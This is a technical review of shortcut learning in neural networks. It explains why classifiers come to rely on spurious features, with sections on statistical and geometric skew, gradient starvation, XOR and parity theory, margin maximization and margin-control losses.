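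C₁·ln[(1 + p)/(1 + √(p(1 − p)))]/ln t ≤ r ≤ C₂·ln[p/(1 − p)]/ln t,

where C₁ and C₂ do not depend on t. Both bounds are zero at p = 0.5 and rise with p. The theorem covers linear classifiers trained with exponential loss on data that a linear boundary can separate. The core features must have the same distribution in the majority and minority groups, which rules out geometric skew, a separate effect in which the minority group needs less weight to fit. Nonlinear networks can also pass through phases in which the core feature has yet to appear, and the theorem does not describe these.

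### Duplicating majority examples

Adding exact copies of training examples changes the size of the groups without changing the max-margin classifier. Nagarajan and colleagues used this to separate statistical skew from geometric skew in neural networks. They took 30,000 MNIST digits, labelled 0–4 or 5–9, and made two versions of each, one with an extra image channel that agreed with the label and one with a channel that disagreed. This gave a control set of 60,000 images in which the shortcut was uninformative. They then copied the images whose channel agreed with the label until these outnumbered the others 10 to 1, for a total of 330,000.

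A fully connected network trained on the larger set was less accurate when the shortcut's correlation was reversed or its scale was changed at test time. Since the two sets contained the same distinct images, the difference must come from how often the network saw each one. Both networks trained for the same number of passes through the data, so the larger set also meant more training steps if the batch size was the same. According to the theory, extra steps should reduce reliance on the shortcut, so they are unlikely to explain the result.

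The effect also appeared in a linear classifier trained on tabular data to predict a person's level of obesity. Nagarajan and colleagues duplicated examples to create a correlation between obesity level and public transport use. In runs of up to 10,000 passes, the shortcut's share of the weight was still falling slowly after the classifier had fitted all the training data. It fell more slowly when the majority made up 85% of the examples than when it made up 75%.

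Nagarajan and colleagues repeated the duplication experiment with a ResNet on CIFAR-10, using coloured lines as the shortcut. The control set had 50,000 images, made by combining each of 5,000 distinct photographs with all ten versions of the line. Duplication increased the set to 455,000 images. The network trained with duplicates was again less robust than the control network. But the control network was also somewhat sensitive to the lines, even though its training data had neither statistical nor geometric skew. They suspect that this sensitivity comes from the way neural networks learn representations, which their linear theory does not cover.

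## How long the intended feature takes to appear

Early gradients can favour the shortcut without determining which feature the network ends up relying on. In the four-point model of statistical skew, the core feature's weight keeps growing after the shortcut's weight has levelled off, so the model relies less on the shortcut as training continues. But that model is linear and gives both features the same scale. If the shortcut has a much larger scale than the core feature, or if the core feature needs a nonlinear rule, the core feature may be almost absent from the network at first and take far longer to appear.

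Most of the theory on this question assumes online training, in which every step uses new examples. The network therefore cannot memorize the minority examples, so any delay comes from the learning process and not from a shortage of data.

### Two timescales in a linear classifier

*Bias in Motion* (Jain, Nobahari and colleagues, 2024) derives the whole course of online training for a linear classifier with many inputs. The data form two equally large clusters with centres on opposite sides of the origin. The shortcut is the direction from one centre to the other. The core feature is a fixed vector, called the teacher, and the sign of its dot product with an input gives the label. The teacher tilts slightly towards the shortcut direction, so an example's cluster predicts its label, but imperfectly. In the paper's main example, the prediction is correct 90% of the time.

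The classifier in training, called the student, minimizes squared error and sees one new example per step. Let v be the squared distance of each centre from the origin, Δ the variance within a cluster in every direction, η the learning rate and d the number of inputs. Time is the number of examples divided by d. The student's component along the shortcut direction converges on a timescale of

1/(η(v + Δ)),

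and the rest of the student on a timescale of

1/(ηΔ).

The network learns the shortcut first because the inputs vary more along the shortcut's direction. This matches Lim and colleagues' result that linear networks learn high-eigenvalue directions faster.

In the example, v = 16, Δ = 0.1 and η = 0.5, so the timescales are 0.12 for the shortcut and 20 for the core feature. With 1,000 inputs, these correspond to about 124 and 20,000 examples. The student first points almost exactly along the shortcut. If its weights start at zero, it becomes more closely aligned with the teacher than with the shortcut after about 3,600 examples, and ends up pointing nearly the same way as the teacher.

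The student's component along the shortcut direction reaches its final value early and stays there, so the student does not unlearn the shortcut during this reversal. Its cosine similarity with the shortcut falls from nearly 1 to 0.17 only because the rest of the vector grows.

The leftover component is enough to ruin accuracy on the minority group. At convergence, the student's cosine similarity with the teacher is 0.97, yet the model's equations imply that it classifies only about 14% of minority examples correctly. In one cluster, 90% of the labels are +1 and 10% are −1, so minimizing squared error brings the student's average score there to 0.8. Individual scores have a standard deviation of only 0.36, so the student labels an example −1 only if its score is more than two standard deviations below that average. The teacher would make no errors, so a noisy core feature is not the cause.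 Alignment with the core feature can therefore greatly overstate how far worst-group accuracy has recovered.

Jain and colleagues also trained two-layer networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with the images divided into a brighter group and a darker one. The loss fell first on the brighter group, but if the darker group was large enough, its loss later became lower. This supports the idea that a network's bias can reverse during training, although brightness only distinguished the groups and was not a shortcut to the label.

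### Parities and staircases

In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) study core features that need a nonlinear rule. Each input is a string of bits with values +1 or −1. The core feature is a function of some of the bits and always equals the label. The shortcut is a simpler function of other bits and equals the label with probability p. The remaining bits are noise.

This research uses two kinds of function, parities and staircases. A parity is the product of all its bits, so a network that has found only some of them gains nothing. A staircase is the sign of x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ and so on, which a network can learn one term at a time. The difficulty of learning a parity grows exponentially with its degree, the number of bits in the function, while that of a staircase grows only polynomially.

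Qiu and colleagues trained two-layer networks with 100 hidden units and counted the epochs they took to reach 97.5% accuracy on data where the shortcut was uninformative. Each epoch was a block of 10,000 new examples. The networks generally took longer when the shortcut was simpler or p was higher. Even a shortcut almost as complex as the core feature caused a substantial delay. The number of epochs changed little until p reached about 0.8 and then rose sharply. Even at p = 0.99, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly.

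Whether the network learned the shortcut first depended on the kind of function. With parities, it first relied almost entirely on the shortcut and learned the core feature later. With staircases, it learned terms of both features at the same time.

For parities, the gradients at the start of training explain why the shortcut leads. If the shortcut has s bits, the core feature has c bits and the whole input has n, the shortcut's initial gradient is larger than the core feature's by a factor of roughly

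(2p − 1)·n^((c − s)/2)

when n is large. The factor 2p − 1 is the same as in the linear model, but the second factor can be enormous. With 101 bits in total, a two-bit shortcut gets a larger gradient than a four-bit core feature as soon as p exceeds about 0.505.

### Why the delay rises so steeply with p

Once part of the network has learned the shortcut, the core feature's gradient shrinks by an amount that Qiu and colleagues calculate. If the shortcut is right with probability p, the best score that uses only the shortcut has size ln(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds of being right. At this score, each majority example influences the next training step with weight 1 − p, and each minority example with weight p.

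The majority makes up a share p of the data and the minority a share 1 − p, so each group's total influence is p(1 − p). The two groups push the shortcut's weight in opposite directions and cancel, but both push towards the core feature. Their combined push is 2p(1 − p), compared with ½ in a network without a useful shortcut. The core feature's gradient is therefore

4p(1 − p)

times what it would otherwise be. This is gradient starvation with an explicit lower limit, because the factor stays above zero as long as some minority examples remain.

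The factor is 0.64 at p = 0.8, 0.36 at p = 0.9 and 0.04 at p = 0.99. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 makes the network learn the core feature only 1.6 times more slowly, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.99 slows learning another 16 times. The formula has no true threshold, but a curve with this shape could look like it has one in an experiment. Qiu and colleagues suggest two other causes: the shortcut gets the larger initial gradient only above a certain p, and neurons that have learned a shortcut are harder to redirect when p is high.

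The calculation assumes that one part of the network has already learned the shortcut as well as possible and that the rest still outputs almost nothing. It gives the size of the core gradient only at that moment, not throughout training.

### Separate neurons and lasting shortcuts

In the experiments with bits, the hidden neurons divided into two subnetworks. Some developed large weights on the shortcut's bits early in training and almost always kept them. The neurons that later learned the core feature had not developed these large weights early on. Qiu and colleagues found the same division in a four-layer network trained on staircases, where neurons of each kind connected mainly to neurons of the same kind in the layer below.

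They also show why a neuron that has learned the shortcut rarely switches to the core feature. When a ReLU neuron has large weights on the shortcut's bits, those bits alone determine whether it is active, so in an idealized version of the network its weights on the core bits receive no gradient. Such neurons use up capacity, so a small network might never learn the core feature.

The evidence from image networks is weaker. Qiu and colleagues refitted the last layer once to predict the core feature and once to predict the shortcut, and counted the neurons with large weights each time. On Waterbirds they found 135 core neurons and 72 shortcut neurons, with 6 in both sets. On MNIST-CIFAR the numbers were 86, 81 and 5. They read the small overlap as a sign of separate subnetworks, but it is no smaller than chance would produce. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 values in its last representation, so two random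 sets of these sizes would share about five neurons on Waterbirds and three on MNIST-CIFAR.

Learning the core feature does not always erase the shortcut. At high p, the shortcut was still easy to decode from the last layer after long training, even with a penalty on the weights. At p of about 0.6, the shortcut faded as the core feature improved.

The loss function explains part of this. At p = 0.9, before the network has learned the core feature, the loss is lowest when the shortcut contributes 2.20 to the score. After the network has learned the core feature, this optimal contribution falls only to 1.10, the value at which the shortcut's weight settles in the four-point model. (The paper gives a limit of zero, which holds for the shortcut's share of the margin but not for its contribution.) At p = 0.6, the two values are 0.41 and 0.20.

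The training algorithm also affects how much of the shortcut a network retains. In *The Rich and the Simple* (2025), three-layer networks trained on staircase data retained less of it with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, than with stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

### An XOR core feature with a linear shortcut

Earlier proofs covered only the start of training. For example, a lemma in *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) shows that gradient descent learns the shortcut quickly while the core feature's weights stay near their initial size. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) follow a two-layer ReLU network up to the point where it would have learned the core feature if there had been no shortcut.

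Each input has d bits. The label is −x₁x₂, the XOR of the first two bits, and the shortcut is the third bit, which equals the label with probability p. SGD trains both layers with cross-entropy loss, on a large batch of new examples at every step. The weights start at a small size θ. Each hidden neuron computes a·ReLU(w·x), and the proof tracks how much of w lies on the shortcut bit and how much on the first two bits.

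Phase Ia is very short, about √(log d/d)/η steps. Because the shortcut is linear, the gradient immediately pushes each neuron's shortcut weight towards the sign of its output weight a. The shortcut weight starts at a random value about 1/√d the size of a, so a few small steps are enough to make its sign match that of a in every neuron.

In Phase Ib, which lasts about log(log d)/η steps, the shortcut weights grow exponentially. When w·x increases with the shortcut bit and a has the same sign as the shortcut weight, growth in either a or the shortcut weight increases the gradient on the other. The core weights can also grow exponentially, and nothing suppresses them yet. But the term that starts their growth is smaller by a factor of about √d, so they are still close to their initial size at the end of the phase. By then, the network's output matches the shortcut bit on almost every input.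 Majority margins are positive, and minority margins are negative and of similar size.

Phase II takes up most of training, about (log d/log(log d) + log(1/θ))/η steps. If γ is the average size of the margins, each step changes a shortcut weight w_s by approximately

η·w_s·(p − 1/(1 + e^(−γ))).

The shortcut's growth slows as the majority margins increase, and would stop when γ reaches ln(p/(1 − p)). Meanwhile, the shortcut suppresses the core feature. It leaves the majority examples with little influence, and it increasingly determines which neurons are active, so the core bits seldom make a difference.

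The theorem covers on the order of log(d)/η steps, which matches the sample size that suffices for XOR alone. After these steps, accuracy is at least 1 − d^(−C) on the majority and at most d^(−C) on the minority, for a positive constant C, so minority accuracy tends to 0 as d grows.

The proof requires the minority share, 1 − p, to shrink faster than 1/log d as the dimension d grows. Otherwise the shortcut weights would stop growing before the end of Phase II, and the proof relies on their growth throughout that phase. A fixed minority share, such as the 5% in Waterbirds, does not meet this condition. The condition specifies a rate but no constant, so it gives no cut-off for a particular dataset. The theorem also assumes independent noise bits, one core feature, one shortcut and a two-layer network.

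### When the minority share stays constant

LaBonte and Muthukumar offer what they describe as preliminary evidence for a constant minority share, from simulations and an idealized calculation. They trained networks with 10 hidden neurons on inputs of 100 bits. When the minority share was large enough, several neurons began to learn XOR around step 500, after about 2.5 million examples. The shortcut weights rose exponentially and then fell, but did not disappear. Each neuron ended up with either the core feature or the shortcut, as in Qiu and colleagues' experiments. With a large enough share, the network eventually classified both groups perfectly.

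The calculation reduces the network to one representative neuron whose output weight has the same size as its shortcut weight. Without a core feature, the squared shortcut weight settles at ln(p/(1 − p)). A small core weight then grows exponentially at a rate of

R = 2p(1 − p)·ln(p/(1 − p)).

This contains the same 4p(1 − p) as the gradient calculation above, multiplied by half the log-odds. If the core weight starts at w₀, it catches up with the shortcut weight after a time of

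ln(√(ln(p/(1 − p)))/w₀)/R,

where time is the number of steps times the learning rate. The table takes w₀ = 0.001.

| p | 4p(1 − p) | Growth rate R | Time to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.96 | 0.19 | 33 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 18 |
| 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 27 |
| 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 84 |
| 0.999 | 0.004 | 0.014 | 571 |

At high p, both columns of rates fall towards zero, so the core feature takes longer to appear. Below about p = 0.82, however, R rises with p, which would mean that a stronger shortcut speeds up the core feature. This is probably a result of reducing the network to one neuron. A weak shortcut leaves that neuron with a small output weight, which slows everything it learns. In a real network, a neuron could increase its output weight by learning XOR instead. The simulations support this explanation, since the core feature grew in neurons with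 little of the shortcut.

### Why the results do not conflict

Qiu and colleagues found that networks eventually learn the core feature even at p = 0.99, while LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that accuracy on minority examples goes to zero. The results differ mainly because of the minority share and the training budget. Qiu and colleagues kept p fixed and trained for as long as necessary. In the theorem, the minority share goes to zero and training ends after the number of examples needed to learn XOR alone, so the theorem does not rule out that the network learns XOR later.

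How much earlier the network learns the shortcut depends on how much simpler the shortcut is than the core feature. In the linear model, this lead depends on how much more the data vary along the shortcut than along other directions. For parities, it grows with the difference in degree and the length of the input. Once the network has learned the shortcut, the share of minority examples determines how much gradient remains for the core feature, and the length of training determines whether the network has time to learn it.

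The studies also differ in what it means to eventually learn the core feature. The parity networks gave the right answer on balanced data, and so did the XOR networks with enough minority examples. The linear student's weights came to point in the teacher's direction, but it still misclassified most of the minority. It was trained with squared error, which penalizes scores that are too large as well as too small. Its core weight therefore cannot keep growing until it outweighs the shortcut, as it could with cross-entropy.

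### Finite datasets

If each example is used once, Jain and colleagues' student has a training time of n/d on a dataset of n examples. In their case with 1,000 inputs, the student would learn the shortcut almost completely from 1,000 examples but get only 5% of the way to learning the core component. Qiu and colleagues' theory implies that a higher p raises the number of examples needed, by a factor of up to 1/(4p(1 − p)) if the slow phase dominates training. LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem predicts almost complete failure on a rare minority if the dataset is just large enough to learn XOR when there is no shortcut.

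None of these theories covers repeated passes through the same data. Extra passes give the network more time to learn slow features, but they also let it memorize the minority examples, after which those examples no longer help it learn the core feature.

In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, networks trained on limited data often never fully learned the core feature, rather than just learning it later. With 20,000 examples, many parity networks never learned it well, and the result depended heavily on the random initial weights. With 40,000 examples, final performance was much worse when p was above 0.9. A harder staircase task used 60,000 examples, a core feature of degree 14 and a shortcut of degree 10. Accuracy on balanced data was 88% after training at p = 0.5 and 78% at p = 0.9. In another task, networks had to tell cats from dogs, and the shortcut was a car or truck in the same image.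 Accuracy on balanced data was 85% after training at p = 0.5 and 69% at p = 0.95.

On Waterbirds, networks that started from random weights never learned the bird feature, though the small number of images may be part of the reason.

Repeated passes do not always end this way, and higher p does not always make the core feature harder to learn. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, trained small transformers for 15,000 epochs on 16,384 sequences of five integers. The label was whether the sum was odd or even, and the shortcut was whether the largest integer was odd or even. They counted a run as successful if it ever reached 100% accuracy on sequences where the shortcut gave the wrong label.

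Two-layer transformers with two attention heads succeeded in none of 30 runs at p = 0.5, 13 at p = 0.7 and 23 at p = 0.9. Transformers with one layer and one head showed the opposite pattern, with 10 successful runs at p = 0.5 and none at p = 0.9. In the two-layer models at p = 0.9, recovery on the minority began anywhere from a few hundred to more than 10,000 epochs into training, so many of the successful runs would have looked like failures if training had stopped after 1,000 epochs.

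Chou and Hoang suggest that once the network uses the shortcut to fit the majority, the minority's larger gradients reorganize it around the true rule. At p = 0.9, those gradients were at least about nine times as large as the majority's. But at a ratio of nine to one, the two groups' effects on the shortcut cancel, as in the four-point model. The one-layer models that kept using the shortcut had a ratio of 8.8, so the gradient imbalance alone cannot be enough.

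Learning the shortcut may instead have helped the network learn the intended feature. To use the shortcut, a network must learn whether a number is odd or even, which it also needs for the sum. The features in Qiu and colleagues' data use separate bits, so learning one doesn't help in this way with the other. Results from a three-class version of the task are consistent with this explanation. In that version, the shortcut was the remainder of the first number after division by three, and the label was the remainder of the sum. Two-layer, two-head transformers succeeded in 90% of runs when the shortcut was right half the time and in 93% when it was right only 15% of the time, but in none when it was right a third of the time, which is chance level.

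## Margin maximization after the training data are fitted

A network trained for many passes over the same data usually classifies every training example correctly long before training stops. Cross-entropy loss keeps changing the weights after that point. For linear classifiers, theory predicts that the weights move toward the max-margin classifier, which may rely on a shortcut even when the core feature alone separates the classes.

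### The drift toward the max-margin classifier

If the training data are linearly separable, meaning that some linear classifier gets every example right, the weights grow for as long as training continues. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the direction of the weights still converges to that of the max-margin classifier.

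An example's influence on training shrinks roughly as e^(−m) once its margin m is large. If the closest examples have a margin of 10 and the others have a margin of 15, each of the closest has about 148 times as much influence as each of the others. Further growth in the weights then comes almost entirely from the examples nearest the boundary, which are the ones that define the max-margin classifier.

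The weights converge to the max-margin direction as slowly as in the four-point model of statistical skew, and the remaining deviation shrinks roughly as 1/ln t after t steps. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the weights in late training as growing in length while slowly rotating. Puli and colleagues cite similar proofs for two other common optimizers, Adam and RMSProp, but note that losses with a slower, polynomial decay do not lead to the max-margin classifier.

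*On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) uses this convergence to explain why trained models generalize well, since classifiers with large margins have proven error bounds. But these bounds normally apply to new examples from the training distribution, where the shortcut still works.

### Tasks that should not need a shortcut

Nagarajan and colleagues looked for the simplest conditions under which a linear classifier still relies on a shortcut. They call a task easy to learn if it meets five conditions:

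- The core feature determines the label without error.
- The core feature has the same distribution in training and deployment.
- The core feature and the shortcut are independent once the label is known.
- The shortcut takes only two values in training, +B and −B.
- The two features occupy separate parts of the input.

Each condition rules out a different cause of failure. For example, the fourth condition excludes large collections of weak shortcuts. In one experiment that broke this condition, each pixel in an extra image channel agreed with the label only 55% or 60% of the time, but the sum of the pixels identified the class. Accuracy fell to zero when the pixels were reversed at test time.

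Another experiment broke the fifth condition by adding a line to one colour channel of every CIFAR-10 image, regardless of class. Making the line brighter at test time lowered a ResNet's accuracy by at least 27%. That channel also contained a faint copy of the photograph, so the network could not use the copy without also responding to the line. When the channel contained only the line, changing the line's brightness had no effect.

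The four-point dataset used to study statistical skew meets all five conditions, and its max-margin classifier ignores the shortcut. Nagarajan and colleagues found a different result on an MNIST task that also meets the conditions. They passed each digit through 50,000 random ReLU units, which made the two classes linearly separable, and added one number as the shortcut. The more strongly the shortcut correlated with the label in training, the less accurate the max-margin classifier was when they reversed that correlation.

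### Geometric skew

Digits vary within a class, and some are harder to classify than others. Nagarajan and colleagues found that larger training sets required larger weights to give every digit a margin of at least 1. They observed this pattern but did not prove it, and they suspect it arises because larger sets contain more of the rare, difficult examples. Since the minority group is small, the core feature can classify it with smaller weights than the whole dataset requires, and this difference is called the geometric skew.

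Suppose the hardest majority examples have a core value of 0.1·y, where y is the label, and the hardest minority examples have one of 2.5·y. The shortcut equals y in the majority and −y in the minority. A classifier that uses only the core feature needs a weight of 10 to give the majority a margin of 1. The max-margin classifier has a core weight of 0.77 and a shortcut weight of 0.92, for a norm of only 1.2. The shortcut provides most of the majority's margin, and the core feature is strong enough in the minority to overcome it. If a new example has a core value of 0.1·y and a reversed shortcut, its margin is −0.85 and the classifier gets it wrong.

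The general theorem uses the ratio

r = (norm needed for the minority)/(norm needed for all the data),

where both norms are for classifiers that use only the core feature. In the example, r = 0.4/10 = 0.04. When the shortcut's scale B is 1, the max-margin classifier's shortcut weight w_s satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ w_s ≤ 1/r − 1.

The lower bound comes from comparing two classifiers. One with a shortcut weight of 1 needs the core feature only for the minority, where that feature must contribute a margin of 2 to offset the shortcut's −1. This takes a norm of about twice the minority norm. A classifier with a smaller shortcut weight, w_s, must get at least 1 − w_s of the majority's margin from the core feature, which takes a norm of about (1 − w_s) times the norm for all the data. The max-margin classifier cannot have a larger norm than the first classifier, so its w_s must be at least about 1 −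 2r. The published bound uses √r instead of r, which is weaker but still valid.

For the upper bound, a shortcut weight of w_s lowers the margin on minority examples by w_s, so the core feature must provide a margin of 1 + w_s on them. The norm needed for this cannot exceed the norm of the classifier that fits all the data using only the core feature.

| r | Bounds on the shortcut weight | Effect of reversing the shortcut on a margin of 1 |
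|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | At least 0.6 | Falls to −0.2 or lower, an error |
| 0.5 | At most 1 | Undetermined |
| 0.9 | At most 0.11 | Stays at 0.78 or higher |

As p approaches 1, the minority group shrinks, r approaches 0 and the shortcut weight approaches 1. As p approaches 0.5, the two groups become similar in size and r approaches 1, which forces the shortcut weight towards 0.

The lower bound also requires that either the shortcut's scale or the norm needed to classify all the data by the core feature be large. If the core values in the example were ten times as large, r would still be 0.04, but the shortcut weight would be 0.5, below the bound of 0.6. A shortcut is less useful if small weights on the core feature already separate the data. A positive shortcut weight does not always cause errors. Puli and colleagues trained a linear classifier that gave the shortcut some weight but still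 scored 100% on test data.

### Tests of geometric skew

The clearest test outside image data used the same obesity data as the duplication experiments. Nagarajan and colleagues selected 581 training examples in which public transport use, the shortcut, agreed with the label and 10 in which it did not. The max-margin classifier scored 99.5% on test examples where the shortcut agreed with the label and 57.2% where it did not. The classifier made no test errors before they created the correlation. The norm needed to classify the data without the shortcut also increased with the number of examples, as the explanation requires.

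The evidence for neural networks is less direct. Nagarajan and colleagues marked CIFAR-10 images with coloured lines whose pattern matched the class in half of the training images. A ResNet's accuracy fell by at least 10% when this relationship changed at test time.

A separate experiment used cat and dog photographs with no correlation between colour and label. About 99.9% of the training images were bluish and the rest greenish. When all the test images were greenish, a ResNet's accuracy fell by at least 20%. Nagarajan and colleagues attribute the drop to the difference between the blue and green channels, which is a copy of the photograph in bluish images and a negative of it in greenish ones. A rule that uses this difference can identify the animal in nearly all the training images but gives the wrong answer for greenish ones. The drop was smaller when 10% of the training images were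 greenish.

Neural networks have no single agreed definition of margin, so the paper measures how far their weights move from their starting values. The weights generally moved further to fit larger datasets, although in one ResNet experiment the distance levelled off because the learning rate was falling. This makes geometric skew plausible in neural networks, but statistical skew could also have contributed to the drops in accuracy.

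Copying or reweighting minority examples leaves the max-margin classifier unchanged, so it does not remove geometric skew. Nagarajan and colleagues propose requiring a larger margin for the minority. In the example above, a margin of 25 for the minority and 1 for the majority brings the shortcut weight to zero. Setting separate margins requires knowing which examples belong to the minority.

### Memorizing the exceptions

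Geometric skew depends on variation in the core feature, but Puli and colleagues show that the max-margin classifier can rely on a shortcut in preference to the core feature even when the core feature is equally clear in every example. In their linear perception task, the core feature equals the label y, the shortcut equals B or −B, and the remaining d − 2 coordinates are noise. A classifier with a weight of 1 on the core feature and 0 on every other coordinate gives every example a margin of 1.

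Alternatively, the classifier can use the shortcut for the majority and memorize the minority. A shortcut weight of 1/B gives majority examples a margin of 1 and minority examples a margin of −1. The classifier can correct the error on each minority example by adding weight along that example's noise. This barely affects the other examples, because two random noise vectors are almost perpendicular in high dimensions.

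If the minority has k examples, the squared norm of this classifier is approximately

1/B² + 4k/d.

With B = 10, d = 1,000 and k = 10, this is 0.05, compared with 1 for the core-only classifier. The max-margin classifier therefore relies mostly on the shortcut and memorization, even though the core feature alone fits the training data perfectly. Chance overlaps between the noise vectors raise the actual norm somewhat, which the proof accounts for.

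The theorem applies when the number of training examples n is large enough and the minority makes up less than a tenth of them. It also requires d to be at least a constant times k·ln(3n), and B to exceed another constant times √(d/k). Under these conditions, the shortcut contributes more to the score than the core feature with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n). Memorized noise does not help with new examples, so accuracy on new minority examples is at most 50%. The model can have fewer weights than training examples, so this failure does not require overparameterization.

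In Puli and colleagues' experiment with 300 coordinates, the classifier scored about 90% on new majority examples but only about 30% on new minority examples. The theorem may not explain this result, because with about 100 minority examples among the 1,000 in training, the memorizing classifier above would have a squared norm of about 1.3, larger than the core-only classifier's. The shortcut's large scale also gave it a strong advantage in the first gradient steps, and slow convergence could have preserved that advantage.

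A two-layer network with 200 hidden units failed in a similar way. After 40,000 passes through 3,000 training examples, it classified all of them correctly but scored below 40% when the shortcut's correlation was reversed.

### Controlling the margins

A classifier that uses only the core feature in this task gives every example the same margin. Puli and colleagues prove that when there are more training examples than coordinates, the converse holds with probability 1, so any linear classifier with equal positive margins on all the training examples uses only the core feature. Relying on the shortcut raises the margins of majority examples and lowers those of minority examples, and the noise has too few coordinates to cancel the difference on every example.

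They therefore tested losses that penalize margins above a target, an approach they call margin control. One version follows ordinary cross-entropy up to a margin of u, then rises again as a mirror image:

loss = ln(1 + e^(−m)) if m ≤ u, and ln(1 + e^(m − 2u)) if m > u.

A second version multiplies the margin by a factor that shrinks as the margin grows, and a third adds a logarithmic penalty on large outputs. The fourth is spectral decoupling, which penalizes squared outputs.

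On the linear task and with the two-layer network, all four raised test accuracy to about 100%. Puli and colleagues also argue that equal margins explain spectral decoupling better than the theory of gradient starvation does. That theory assumes that training examples are nearly perpendicular in the kernel. In the linear task, two examples with the same label and shortcut typically have a dot product of about 101. The assumption therefore fails, but spectral decoupling still works.

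They then fine-tuned pretrained networks on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments. In CivilComments, the task is to identify toxic online comments, and mentions of demographic groups are the shortcut. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, with the range across the four margin-control losses.

| Dataset | Settings chosen with group labels: standard training | Settings chosen with group labels: margin control | Settings chosen without group labels: standard training | Settings chosen without group labels: margin control |
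|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 70.8 | 75.9–80.5 | 69.1 | 74.5–78.7 |
| CelebA | 72.8 | 79.4–82.8 | 57.5 | 70.3–76.7 |
| CivilComments | 60.1 | 67.8–69.9 | 60.7 | 65.6–67.8 |

Margin control did better than standard training in every comparison, although each result is an average of only two runs. The losses also had separate settings for each class to handle class imbalance, which may explain some of the improvement.

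These networks are overparameterized, so the proof about equal margins does not cover them. Such a network could use the shortcut for the majority, memorize the minority and still give every training example the same margin. The results are good evidence that limiting margins helps in practice, but they do not show that margin maximization causes most of the reliance on shortcuts in large networks. Some of the remaining errors on CelebA come from incorrect hair-colour labels. Even when trained on equally sized groups, a network using one margin-control loss reached a worst-group accuracy of only 89%.

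### Why margin control can leave the shortcut in place

Lim and colleagues show that a linear network can still favour the shortcut under a strong penalty on its outputs. As the spectral decoupling penalty ½λm² gets stronger, the margins become small, and the cross-entropy loss is close to ln 2 − m/2. Apart from a constant, the total loss on each example is then approximately

½λ(m − 1/(2λ))².

This is squared error with a smaller target, which changes the overall size of the weights but not their ratios. The network therefore approaches the same decision boundary as with ordinary squared error. In Lim and colleagues' noisy clusters, that boundary favours the larger, shortcut-aligned clusters. They saw the same convergence with λ = 1 in a two-layer ReLU network trained on four clusters in a plane.

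The two papers make different assumptions about noise. In Puli and colleagues' task, the core feature has no noise, so squared error also selects the core feature alone when there are more examples than coordinates. In Lim and colleagues' task, the clusters overlap, and the best squared-error predictor uses the shortcut because the shortcut carries useful information. Margin control can remove the extra reliance on the shortcut that comes from maximizing margins, but not the reliance that improves predictions on the training distribution.

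### Two meanings of margin

Shah and colleagues found that neural networks rely on simple features even when this leaves them with very small margins. This does not necessarily contradict the theory that training maximizes margins, because the two results define margin differently. Shah and colleagues measure the shortest distance in input space from an example to the decision boundary, which is the size of the smallest change to the input that can alter the prediction.

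Theories of training instead compare the smallest score margin with the size of the network's weights. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets*, define the normalized margin as

γ = (smallest value of y·f(x))/‖θ‖^L,

where θ contains all the weights, and L is the power by which the output grows when all the weights are scaled up. In a linear classifier, L = 1 and γ is also the distance to the boundary. In a two-layer network without bias terms, L = 2 and the two quantities can rank classifiers differently.

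Suppose one coordinate is 0.2 for positive examples and −0.2 for negative ones, while on another the classes alternate at the whole numbers from −3 to 3. A linear rule on the first coordinate puts every example 0.2 from the boundary. A zigzag rule on the second puts every example 0.5 from the boundary, so it is more robust to changes in the input. But to give every example a score margin of at least 1, the zigzag must reverse its slope five times. This requires a two-layer ReLU network with a squared weight norm of at least 40, even if bias terms are left out of the norm, compared with 20 for the linear rule. The linear rule therefore has the larger normalized margin, even though its boundary is closer to the examples.

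The two definitions do not fully resolve the conflict, because a nonlinear network may not reach the largest normalized margin. Lyu and colleagues state the general result for networks whose output scales as a fixed power of their weights. Once the loss falls below ln 2/n, training with very small steps leads to a direction that satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum margin. These conditions are necessary for an optimum, but a classifier with a smaller margin can also satisfy them.

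A stronger theorem holds for two-layer networks with leaky ReLU units, which shrink negative inputs instead of setting them to zero. The data must be linearly separable and symmetric, meaning that for every example x, the training set also contains −x with the opposite label. If the initial weights are small enough, the network converges to the linear max-margin classifier. This simple solution also has the largest normalized margin, because combining each hidden unit with its mirror image makes the network linear without lowering its normalized margin on symmetric data.

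Adding just three suitably chosen points to any linearly separable dataset can break that agreement. Lyu and colleagues prove that the network can then converge to a linear classifier with a smaller margin than a nonlinear one could achieve. Its hidden units align with a few directions early in training, and the network does not reach the larger-margin classifier however long training continues.

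Early training can determine which solution the network approaches later. Shah and colleagues' theorem covers only the early stage, while Soudry and colleagues describe what a linear classifier approaches as training time goes to infinity. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* proves that simplicity bias becomes stronger late in training on data with an XOR-like pattern. Its experiments on images support the idea that features from the middle of training may transfer better to new distributions than those from the end.

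## Model size, depth and architecture

A classifier can follow the shortcut and memorize the exceptions only if it has enough parameters. Larger networks might therefore depend more on shortcuts. Sagawa and colleagues tested this in their 2020 paper on overparameterization.

### Larger models under reweighted training

Most of the experiments used reweighting, which divides each example's loss by its group's share of the training data so that all four groups count equally. In the reweighted data, the shortcut agrees with the label half the time, so predicting from the shortcut alone does no better than chance.

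The CelebA experiment trained ten-layer ResNets with widths from 1 to 96. The Waterbirds experiment passed the output of a frozen, pretrained ResNet-18 through up to 10,000 random ReLU units and trained a linear classifier on the result. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Best small model, reweighted | Large models, reweighted | Standard training, all sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
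| CelebA | 74.4 | Below 40 | Below 50 |
| Waterbirds | 73.4 | 57.6 at best | About 56 |

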